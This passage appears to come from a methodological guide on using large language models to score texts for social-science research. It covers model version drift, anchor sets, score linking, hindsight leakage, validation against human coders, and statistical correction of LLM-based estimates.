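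In a 2023 comparison by Chen and colleagues, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 27% of opinion questions. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), who cite this result in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, found that three versions of the model differed in how harmful they rated various claims, including control items such as "A circle is round."

### Changes that nobody announces

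Researchers usually reach a model through an endpoint, an address their script sends prompts to. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can keep working normally while the provider changes the model's weights or numerical precision, or the software or hardware it runs on.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes on 189 endpoints from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nebius, a company that hosts open models, replied that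 it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the endpoints ran such models, so the count partly reflects the sample. Even so, choosing an open model gives little protection if another company runs it. The service matters for closed models too. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in a dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service, but they did detect one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Dai and colleagues don't state which version of GPT-4o they used to score the oil news, so another team couldn't be sure of using the same one.

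A suspected change in the model is a reason to check the scores, since a difference in token probabilities may be too small to affect any of them. Monitoring token probabilities costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but many providers withhold them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the returned text. The method searches for prompts whose answers can change when the model changes slightly, and then repeats those prompts.

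To see how such changes affect judgements, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. They rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from -5 to 5, and those of 15 possible reforms from 1 to 5. The service behind the chatbots changed at least three times:

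- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less effective.
- Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September. The average size of its scores for presidential actions, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and stayed low.
- On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores. At one of its two settings, the average size was 2.04, compared with 2.80 on the other days before Opus 5.5 came out. It returned to normal on the day of that release, and Vasilyev found no explanation.

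Apart from Mistral, drift was small. A configuration's ratings of the same action differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more when they were 25 days apart than when they were one day apart. Different models' ratings on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, though the two settings of Opus 5 differed by only 0.38. As long as the service stayed the same, waiting 25 days therefore changed the ratings much less than switching models did.

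Vasilyev used consumer chat services, which can search the web and switch models without notice. A researcher who sends prompts to a dated version of a model has more control. Even so, a researcher who scores texts over several weeks should include some check texts in every batch, because checks on only the first and last days of the month would have missed the Opus 5 episode.

### When a model disappears

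A provider can also end a study's access to a model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones, so there are no English scores from that model. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its user interface in 2025, restored it and removed it again in 2026. Removal from the chat product doesn't necessarily end access for scripts, but it shows how little control researchers have over when a model is withdrawn.

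*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* recommends testing an open-weight backup before the main model retires. In all five primary tasks where a closed model performed best, at least one open-weight model was not significantly less accurate. These were classification tasks with a few hundred texts each, so the comparisons could have missed real differences of several percentage points.

Equal accuracy also doesn't make two models interchangeable in a time series. Suppose each misjudges 20% of articles, but the first model's errors are always too positive and the second's are always too negative. Switching from the first to the second would make the index fall suddenly.

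### New language and new events

A model that never changes can still become less suitable for its task. It may have finished training before a sanctions programme got its name, or before a group of oil producers signed a pact. If a producer then leaves the pact, the model may not recognise that more supply is likely. This differs from version drift because the same article would still get the same score.

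*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) offers indirect evidence that the language that models encounter keeps changing. It found that the average content within a single large training collection shifted over the years by about as much as two different collections differ from each other. The comparison doesn't show how much this change worsens scoring, which probably depends on the subject.

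Human coders who follow the news pick up new terms without retraining. Following the news can also make their scoring drift, since a coder who has seen several output cuts fail to raise the price may score the next one lower. A fixed model may instead misread new terms, and old check texts can't reveal this because they don't contain those terms. The researcher therefore needs people to code some recent articles for comparison.

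### What linking can repair

The oil-news study shows how a change of model would affect an index, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-3b scored the same 8,639 articles. GPT-4o's polarity scores had a mean of 0.295 and a standard deviation of 0.432, compared with 0.111 and 0.346 for Llama. If Dai and colleagues had switched from GPT-4o to Llama at the end of 2022, the tone of the news would have appeared to fall by 0.18 immediately. That is about a sixth of the range of GPT-4o's weekly polarity over the six years, which ran from -0.35 to 0.71.

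Linear linking gives the new model's scores the mean and spread of the old model's. If $G$ stands for GPT-4o, $L$ for Llama, and $s_G$ and $s_L$ for their standard deviations, the linked score is

$$L' = \bar{G} + \frac{s_G}{s_L}(L-\bar{L}) = 0.157 + 1.25L$$

A Llama score of 0.2 becomes 0.41. The linked scores average 0.295 over the whole sample, so the false fall disappears. The linking works only because both models scored the same articles. Matching Llama's average for 2023 to 2025 to GPT-4o's average for 2020 to 2022 would also have erased any real change in the news.

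Linking can't repair the correlation of 0.68, since correlation ignores differences in average and spread. Once both sets have the same mean and the same standard deviation $s$, the typical gap between two scores for one article (the root mean square) is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)} = 0.432\sqrt{2(1-0.681)} = 0.35$$

It was 0.37 before linking, so linking improves the scores of individual articles very little. Weekly figures would also remain unreliable, because the two models' weekly averages correlated at only 0.53.

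The shape of the distributions causes further problems. Llama's top score of 0.9 becomes 1.28, which is off the scale, and lowering it to 1 would change the average again. The 42% of articles that Llama scored as exactly 0 all become 0.157, and no formula based on Llama's polarity alone can give them different scores.

The researcher could instead use regression to predict each GPT-4o score from the Llama score. That reduces the typical gap to 0.32, but the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the news would seem to become calmer on the day of the switch. Regression is better for estimating single scores, while linking better preserves the spread of a series.

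The weekly index would need more than one link, because Llama also gave lower average scores for relevance, which determines how much each article counts, and for the other three dimensions.

Replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller model from another company is a severe test. Successive versions of one model may agree more closely, and Guo found a median correlation of 0.77 between the rankings of different Opus versions. But GPT-4o and Llama correlated more strongly than any other pair of the four polarity sources in the oil study. Llama's scores correlated at only 0.47 with those of FinBERT and Alpha Vantage.

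### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed group of texts that the researcher rescores on a schedule to detect and correct version drift. Because the texts stay the same, a change in their average score can't come from changes in the news.

To find out how large such a set should be, Sunkavalli repeatedly drew small groups of essays from those the models had scored and tested whether the old and new versions scored them differently. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

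The number depends on how unevenly the change affects individual texts. For GPT-4o and Llama, the differences between the two polarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.32. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of size $d$ at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.32}{d}\right)^2$$

articles. That gives about 25 for the actual shift of 0.18, but more than 300 for a shift of 0.05.

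Correcting a shift takes more texts than noticing it. With 100 anchor articles, the estimated shift between GPT-4o and Llama would have a margin of error of about 0.06. Any error in the correction also biases every later week's score in the same direction.

Anchor texts should come from the study's own collection and cover the whole scale, because a new version may change high and low scores by different amounts. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models Sunkavalli tested scored strong essays more harshly than weak ones, relative to human markers, so a single correction would be wrong at both ends of the scale. The researcher should also add recent articles to the anchors from time to time and score them with the current version before the next change. The anchors should stay private until the study is finished, because *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for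 Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that published texts and labels can end up in a model's training data.

An anchor set without human scores can show that the model changed, but not which version is more accurate. Agreement with human scores rose when Nova 2 Lite replaced Nova Lite. Converting the newer model's scores back to the old scale would keep the series continuous, but might also preserve the older model's bias.

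### Keeping the old model or replacing its scores

The easiest precaution is to pin the version by requesting a specific dated release instead of whatever the provider currently offers. The lack of detected changes on OpenAI's endpoints suggests that a pinned version can stay unchanged for months. But the researcher has to trust the provider not to alter that version, which is available only until the provider retires it.

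A researcher can avoid that dependence by downloading an open-weight model and running it locally. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises saving the exact model, its numerical precision and the software settings, because the computing environment can also affect scores. Larger models need expensive hardware, and smaller ones may not be good enough. Llama 3.2-3b would have been easy to preserve, but its scores predicted oil prices less well than GPT-4o's.

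In any study, researchers can store each prompt and reply, along with the model name, settings and date. Others can then repeat the statistical analysis and look for errors even if the model no longer exists. They can't use these records to score new articles or to find out whether the model would have given the same scores again. Copyright and privacy rules may also prevent the researchers from sharing the texts.

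When a change is planned, the researcher can run both models on all new articles for perhaps a few months. This links the two models' scores using current language, but a quiet period may contain few very positive or negative articles. If the old model becomes unavailable without warning, the researcher can still score a random sample of old articles with the new model and compare the results with the old model's stored scores.

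Rescoring every article with the new model removes the break in the series. The cost is modest for 8,639 short articles but could be high for millions. Rescoring may change earlier results, so the researcher should publish both versions of the series and explain where they lead to different conclusions.

### Models that know what happened next

A different risk of rescoring old texts with a newer model is that the model may have learned how the events turned out. Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers that an earlier ICLR conference had decided on. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them, while Opus 4.6 recognised one. Opus 5.5 also named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name.

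Recognition doesn't always change the score. Opus 5.5 accepted 5 of the 14 papers it claimed to recognise in its reviews, about as many as Guo expected from its other reviews. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 papers it claimed to recognise in its reviews, when Guo expected about five. The conference had rejected three of these 11, and the authors had withdrawn another. Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognise papers that first appeared months after its release, so asking a model whether it knows a text is a poor test of whether it has seen the text before.

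Hindsight could make forecasts based on oil news look better than they are. Dai and colleagues predicted each week's price movement using only articles from earlier weeks. This keeps later articles out of the forecast, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so its training data could still have covered the aftermath of many articles from 2020 to 2023. A reader in early March 2020 might have given a report of failed talks between oil producers a polarity of -0.5. A model trained on text about the crash that followed might return -0.9, and the forecast would then benefit from information that no trader had at the time.

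Nobody has shown that this happened in the oil study. One could check by comparing the accuracy of forecasts for weeks before and after the model's training data ends. A large drop would be suspicious, although a couple of years of weekly prices may be too little data to distinguish hindsight from an unusually unpredictable market. Rescoring all the articles with a model trained in 2026 would make this check impossible, because every week in the sample would fall before that model's training data ends.

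Removing names and dates from the articles makes events harder to recognise, but it may also remove information the model needs to judge the effect on the price. An archived model whose training ended before the events is safer, if one exists and scores articles accurately enough. For new articles, the researcher can score each one on the day it appears and store the result with a timestamp, so the score can't reflect anything that happened later.

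## Human-coded samples and the effect of error on results

Rescoring old texts can show that a model's scores have changed, but not whether the original scores were right. To check that, a researcher needs a standard to compare them with. For most properties of texts, the best available standard is a human-coded sample, a random subset of the texts scored by trained people. The researcher can also use this sample to see how the model's errors affect an index or a regression, and to help correct the result.

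### Designing the accuracy test

Coders should score the texts without seeing the LLM scores. Haman describes an experiment in which Schroeder and colleagues gave annotators suggestions from an LLM. On subjective tasks, the suggestions changed the labels annotators chose, and using those labels as the standard can make a model look more accurate than it is.

Coders may also consult a model without telling anyone. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, use LLMs to do them. Testing a model against their labels could mean comparing two models. Coders who label price polarity also shouldn't know how the oil price moved afterward, since hindsight can influence people as well as models.

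Two or more coders need to code at least some of the texts independently, so that their agreement can be used to assess how reliable the standard is. They can discuss the difficult texts afterwards.

The human-coded texts should be a random sample of those in the study, with extra texts from the ends of the scale if few score there. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 articles have an LLM polarity above 0.7. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them, so the researcher draws 200 from this high-scoring group and 200 from the rest. If human scores average 0.25 lower than LLM scores in the high-scoring group and 0.05 lower in the rest, the plain average of the 400 differences is -0.15. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives the correct average, 0.1 × (-0.25) + 0.9 × (-0.05) = -0.07.

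When researchers choose texts for human coding by their LLM scores, the high group includes some articles that scored above 0.7 only because of random error. People will tend to score these articles lower even if the model is unbiased overall. A gap of 0.25 in the high group therefore doesn't prove that the model exaggerates good news.

The results should include the average difference between human and LLM scores (the bias) and the typical size of a difference, as well as the correlation. If the differences average -0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.40, the root mean squared error is

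$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.40^2} = 0.42$$

Removing the bias would reduce this only to 0.40, so nearly all the error in a single article's score is specific to that article. Most of that error could cancel out in an average of thousands of articles, but the bias would remain. Researchers should also report the bias for different parts of the scale. In the baseball survey, the estimates were too low on average but too high for the unhappiest fans.

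### When the human standard is unreliable

Human scores contain errors too, and random ones lower the correlation between human and LLM scores even when the model has made no mistake. If the human scores have reliability $\rho_H$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_H}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the model would have with human scores free of random error. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_H}$ is called correction for attenuation. For example, if the LLM scores correlate at 0.60 with one coder's scores, and those scores have a reliability of 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

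Averaging several coders' scores has a similar effect without relying on a formula for the final result. The formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.84 for three such coders, so the same LLM scores should correlate with their average at about 0.75 × √0.84, or 0.69. The model would seem to have improved from 0.60 to 0.69, although only the human standard has changed. Two studies may therefore report different correlations for equally good models because their panels differ in size.

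The same problem can make a model look better than human coders. Comparing a model with the average of three coders is an easier test than comparing one coder with another. A fair test compares the model and one coder separately with the average of the other two, then repeats this for each coder.

The correction assumes that the coders' errors are random and unrelated to the model's. If people and the model both mistake grim wording for bad price news, the correlation between their scores is already too high, and the correction raises it further. Averaging doesn't remove errors that coders share, so if ten coders all choose neutral when unsure, the resulting standard will be very consistent but have too many neutral labels.

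The corrected correlation estimates how well the LLM scores would correlate with a better standard. Any regression still uses the actual scores, so the correction is also no reason to treat them as more accurate than they are. Researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations.

### Disputes in which the model may be right

When a model's label differs from the human label, researchers usually count the model as wrong. Hansen examined such cases using Financial PhraseBank, a collection of about 5,000 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people, mostly master's students in finance, accounting or economics, had labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's label differed from the human label for 7 of 100 sentences where the people had been unanimous, and for 29 of 100 where they had agreed less. In every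 case where the labels differed, the human label was neutral, and in most the model's was positive.

To judge the disputed labels without another human standard, Hansen had the model write new sentences to match the label it had chosen, and used software to measure how close they were in meaning to the original. The model also had to label its own sentences correctly and write clearly different sentences for different labels. The model's label passed these tests in about half of the disputes where it was positive and in all of those where it was negative. Hansen concludes that the model sometimes detected economic meaning that people missed, and suggests that people may use neutral when they are unsure.

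This is a reason to look at the disputed sentences again, but weak evidence that the model was right. The same model chose the label and wrote the sentences for the test, so a consistent misunderstanding of what moves share prices could affect both. The students' instructions may also have led them to reserve "neutral" for news too minor to affect the price, in which case the dispute is about the definition of "neutral".

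New coders can settle more disputes if they don't know which label came from the model. When Licht and colleagues tried this with disputed pairs of immigration answers, the coders mostly sided with the model. The review should also include a random selection of texts on which the model and the standard agreed, because reviewing only the disputes can never lower the model's measured accuracy. Suppose they agree on 71 of 100 texts, and reviewers side with the model on 15 of the 29 disputes. The model's accuracy seems to rise from 71% to 86%. But if the model and the standard were both wrong on 6 of the 71 texts, the correct figure is 80%.

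### How errors change a slope

Sentiment scores from a fairly accurate language model can still lead to wrong regression results. How errors in the scores affect the results depends on the kind of error and on whether the score is the predictor or the outcome.

Suppose a researcher uses weekly polarity to predict the change in the oil price, and the true slope is 2.0. If polarity contains random error unrelated to its true value, the estimated slope is, on average,

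$$\beta \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of true polarity and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the error. With variances of 0.04 and 0.01, the slope falls to 2.0 × 0.8, or 1.6. Some weeks look very positive only because of error, and the price doesn't respond to error, so the relationship looks weaker than it is.

If a regression includes both a polarity score with a lot of error and a related score with less, it may attribute some of polarity's effect to the related score. This could be one reason that Dai and colleagues found intensity and uncertainty so useful for forecasting oil prices, though nobody has tested it.

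Now suppose polarity is the outcome, and the researcher wants to know how it responds to inflation. Random error in polarity doesn't change the estimated slope on average, but makes it less precise. If the unexplained variance rises from 0.03 to 0.04, the standard error grows by about 15%.

If compression makes the LLM scores cover only half the true range of polarity, using them as the outcome halves the slope. Using them as the predictor doubles the slope, because each unit of LLM score stands for two units of true polarity.

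| Error in the LLM score | Slope when the score is the predictor | Slope when the score is the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unrelated to the true score | Shrinks | Same on average, but less precise |
| Range compressed to half | Doubles | Halves |
| Every score too high by the same amount | Same | Same |
| Size or direction depends on a group or date | Can change in any direction | Can change in any direction |

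Comparing how well two regressions fit can't detect compression. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, had three GPT models rate metaphors such as "Sarcasm is a knife", and correlated the ratings with averages from human participants. They then replaced the human ratings with the GPT ratings in regressions that predicted how fast people responded to metaphors and how their brain activity changed. The GPT ratings predicted both about as well as the human ratings. This is good evidence that the models' errors did little harm to prediction. But multiplying a predictor by a constant changes the slope without changing the fit, so similar fit alone can't show that the two sets of ratings would give the same effect size.

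Errors that differ between groups are the most dangerous because they can create a false finding. Suppose people would give news agency bulletins and newspaper features the same average polarity, but a model scores the bulletins 0.15 lower because it scores dry language as negative. With 4,000 articles of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error of the difference is 0.01. The false difference of 0.15 would be highly statistically significant, and collecting more articles would make it more so. Version drift can create false differences between dates in the same way.

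Regression results can be misleading even when the labels are highly accurate. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression whose outcome came from labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They note that using only LLM labels as the outcome is valid if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the predictors, but they consider this rare.

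### Stated confidence and the central-bank example

One possible remedy is to drop the scores for which the model states low confidence. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested whether stated confidence is reliable enough for this. Eight models scored texts from 0 to 100 on 14 constructs, including politeness, formality and hate speech, and stated the probability that each score was within a set distance of the human score, for example 10 points.

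Wang and colleagues grouped the scores by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of scores that were within the limit. If scores with 90% confidence were right half the time, the gap for that group would be 40 percentage points. The average gap ranged from 34 to 54 points across models. GPT-5-mini's rankings of the texts were closest to the human coders', with an average rank correlation of 0.61, but its average gap was 47 points. A model that ranks texts well may therefore still state its confidence inaccurately. Errors in the human scores probably explain part of the gap, because a good LLM score counts as wrong if the human score is too far off.

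For the four models Wang and colleagues accessed through an online service, agreement between repeated runs was a worse guide than stated confidence. Token probabilities reduced the gap to about 20 points in four smaller open models. Statistical adjustment reduced it to 4 points or less, but often by moving nearly every confidence figure towards the model's overall accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help to decide which scores to keep. Wang and colleagues had more success training a small classifier on the LLM's scores and stated confidence, which cut the average gap from 40 to 23 points.

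They also show how a confidence filter can affect a result. GPT-5-nano scored about 4,000 sentences on a scale from 0 (dovish) to 100 (hawkish). The sentences came from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 2018 and 2020. For each set of minutes, they subtracted the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones and divided by the total. They then regressed this measure of stance on the change in consumer prices.

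| Labels used for the stance | Slope | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0855 | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, confidence above 90 | 0.0261 | 40% |

With the model's scores, the committee seems to respond to prices a little over half as strongly as it does with human labels. After the filter, the response is less than a third as strong. All three slopes are statistically significant, so a researcher without human labels would have had no sign that the model's scores understated the response.

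Random mistakes in classifying sentences can shrink the slope, even though the LLM score is the outcome and purely random error in an outcome shouldn't do so. The stance of a document depends on the difference between its counts of hawkish and dovish sentences. If a model misclassifies a share $e$ of each type as the other, that difference is multiplied by $1-2e$, which compresses the stance. An error rate of 22% in each direction would reduce the slope from 0.0855 to about 0.048, though other patterns of error could do the same.

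The second fall is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to poor confidence figures, which led the filter to select a misleading set of sentences. But the filter also changes which parts of the minutes count towards the stance. The human slope uses all the sentences. Measuring how much of the fall comes from wrong scores would require a human slope for only the sentences the filter selected.

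### Errors that varied with the person interviewed

The clearest case of errors that vary by group comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), which analysed 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 applied 19 of the sociologists' codes, such as religious aspirations or low ambition for the child's education.

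Ashwin and colleagues subtracted the human codes from the model's codes and tested whether the errors were related to the person's characteristics, including refugee status, education, income and the sex of the child. The errors were related to these characteristics for many codes. The version published in 2025 added Llama 3, and Pita reports that the errors in that version were related to these characteristics for 10 of the 19 codes.

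ChatGPT's coding errors changed the study's conclusions. With the human codes, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambition for their child, and the child's sex made no significant difference. With ChatGPT's codes, the refugee effect became negative and insignificant, while parents of sons were significantly more likely to express low ambition.

ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 91%, but it applied most codes too often, and by different amounts. In the sociologists' coding, secular aspirations were 1.2 times as common as religious ones, compared with about three times in ChatGPT's. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to these errors because most codes were rare, so a model could be right most of the time just by never applying them.

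Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes did better, with 97% accuracy and errors that were related to personal characteristics for only one code. Ashwin and colleagues therefore argue that if a study needs human codes to check an LLM anyway, it may do better to train a classifier on them. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which could learn the sociologists' habits from hundreds of interviews, while the LLMs were given instructions and four examples per code. The LLMs are also old and worked from machine translations into English. Current models may well make fewer errors, but only a comparison with human codes can show whether the remaining errors differ between groups.

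### Wrong conclusions across 37 tasks

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts per task. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, they ran the same regression with human labels and with LLM labels.

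GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues weight these two kinds of case equally, so the overall risk of a wrong conclusion is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2, or 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

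Better labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions, but not reliably. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human coders didn't predict the risk either, though this test had limited power because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. For most of the tasks where they could calculate Krippendorff's alpha, it was a perfect 1.

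Researchers who can choose the model and prompt can also deliberately manipulate their results. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A reader who sees only the chosen combination can't tell that the researcher tried others.

The study counts a result as wrong if it falls on the other side of the 5% significance threshold, so a change in p-value from 0.049 to 0.051 is an error. Near the threshold, the risk of a false positive approached 70%, and even a second team of human coders would have reached some different conclusions. But substantial errors remained far from the threshold, and removing ambiguous texts probably made the tasks easier. The study used yes-or-no labels and models weaker than current ones, so its 31% figure is not an estimate for continuous polarity scores from a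 current model. It does show that good accuracy is no substitute for checking the conclusion itself.

### Correcting an average

Researchers can use a human-coded sample to correct a result as well as to detect that it is wrong. In the basic method, they calculate the result from all the LLM scores, estimate its error from the human-coded texts, and subtract that error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a general method for averages, quantiles and regression slopes that requires no assumptions about the model that supplies the scores.

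*PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives the formula for an average. If $f$ is the LLM score and $Y$ is the human score, with $N$ texts in the full collection and $n$ in the human-coded sample, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose an LLM gives 10,000 articles an average polarity of 0.30. Trained coders score a random sample of 400, and their scores average 0.12 lower than the LLM's for the same articles. The corrected average for all 10,000 articles is 0.30 - 0.12, or 0.18.

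To calculate a confidence interval, the researcher needs the spread of the 400 differences. Let their standard deviation be 0.40. If the study is only about these 10,000 articles, the LLM average is known exactly, and all the uncertainty comes from estimating the difference. The standard error is

$$\frac{0.40}{\sqrt{400}}\sqrt{1-\frac{400}{10{,}000}} = 0.0196$$

The second square root slightly reduces the standard error because the coders have scored 4% of the collection. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.038, so the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.22. If the 10,000 articles are a random sample from a larger collection, and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.50, the standard error rises only to 0.0202 and the rounded interval stays the same.

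The usual confidence interval for the LLM average would be far narrower. With a standard deviation of 0.45, it would run from 0.29 to 0.31 and exclude the corrected figure, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the model's bias.

The researcher could also average the 400 human scores alone, which gives a margin of 0.048. Adding the LLM scores reduces the margin to 0.038. To match that without the LLM, the researcher would need human scores for more than 600 articles. The gain depends on the correlation between the human and LLM scores, which the standard deviations in the example imply is 0.65. If it were only 0.30, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.56 and the margin would be 0.054, worse than using the human scores alone.

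*PPI++* (2023) deals with this weakness by weighting the LLM scores according to how well they predict the human scores. In the example with a correlation of 0.30, multiplying every LLM score by a third before applying the formula would reduce the margin to 0.046. Useless LLM scores would get a multiplier of about zero, which leaves the ordinary average of the human scores.

### Correcting a regression

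Egami and colleagues offer a related method for regressions in which the LLM score is the outcome. They call it design-based supervised learning, because its validity depends on how the researcher chose the texts for human coding and not on the quality of the model. Each text gets a pseudo-score:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human score, $R_i$ is 1 if a person has coded the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text entered the human-coded sample. The prediction can be the LLM score itself, but more often it comes from a second statistical model that uses the LLM score and other information about the text. To avoid overfitting, that second model must be trained on different texts from the ones it predicts scores for.

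In the polarity example, $\pi_i$ is 0.04 for every article. An article that nobody has coded keeps its LLM score. If a coded article has an LLM score of 0.5 and a human score of 0.4, its pseudo-score is 0.5 + 25 × (-0.1), or -2.0. This value is off the scale and doesn't describe the article, because the error is counted once for that article and 24 more times for articles that nobody coded. The average pseudo-score across all 10,000 articles is 0.18, the same as before.

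The researcher then uses the pseudo-scores as the outcome in the regression. If the model scores agency bulletins too low, the pseudo-scores of the human-coded bulletins offset the error, so the false difference disappears on average. The method also works when the researcher has coded more texts from some groups than others, as with the high-scoring articles above, because each correction is divided by the text's probability of being chosen for human coding.

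Pseudo-scores are unsuitable as an ordinary predictor because values such as -2.0 would add a great deal of noise and severely shrink the slope. A study that predicts oil prices from polarity has to apply the correction to the whole slope calculation.

Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one in which people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong. Both greatly reduced false positives, and the second brought them down to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected regressions missed real differences more often than regressions that mixed human and LLM labels, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a confidence interval that accounts for the model's errors is wider and more often includes zero.

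In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 1,000 human labels and no LLM gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%. The comparison favors human labels, however, because they treated the conclusion from the full set of human labels as correct, and the 1,000 labels were part of that set, sometimes as much as 70% of it. LLM scores would add more in a collection of 10,000 or a million uncoded texts.

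### What the correction assumes

The researcher must know each text's probability of entering the human-coded sample, and that probability must be above zero for every text. Coding only the texts that are easiest to obtain breaks this rule. If the coders had scored only articles from 2024, the difference of -0.12 might be wrong for 2020. The model, prompt and settings must also be the same for all the texts, and the 400 coded articles must not include any used to develop the prompt.

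If many of the 400 are reprints of a few agency stories, the true margin is larger than 0.038.

The correction depends mainly on the human scores being right on average. It moves the LLM average to the average the coders would have given, including any bias they share. Random coder error is less serious because it widens the confidence interval without moving its centre. It is therefore usually better to have one person code each of 400 articles than two people code each of 200. Suppose the differences between LLM and human scores have a variance of 0.16 when each article is coded once, and 0.04 of that comes from random coder error. The standard error is then about 0.020 with 400 articles coded once and 0.026 with 200 coded twice, even though double coding gives more reliable scores. The researcher should assign articles to coders at random, so that one coder's severity doesn't distort the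 scores for a particular period, and have two people code a smaller set to measure reliability.

A correction for the overall average doesn't correct comparisons within the data. An average difference of -0.12 could be -0.24 in one year and 0 in the next. With 200 coded articles in each year, the margin for the change between the years is about 0.08, so the study couldn't confirm a rise of 0.05. The oil-news sample covers about 300 weeks, so 400 human codes would provide only one or two per week, too few to correct each week's average. Subtracting 0.12 from every week would lower the whole index without changing its shape, and any errors that varied from week to week would remain. A regression on pseudo-scores uses all 400 codes at once, so it can still correct the slope between polarity and inflation.

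## Testing whether the scores measure the intended construct

Correcting LLM scores with a human-coded sample can't remove a mistake that the coders also make, such as treating grim wording as a sign of uncertainty. Researchers can't observe an article's true level of uncertainty directly, so they can't check either set of scores against it. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of anxiety.

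### What construct validity requires

In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a researcher needs evidence of construct validity whenever no outside standard, or criterion, fully defines what a test should measure. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough for predicting sweat but doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation becomes more convincing if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but not with vocational aims.

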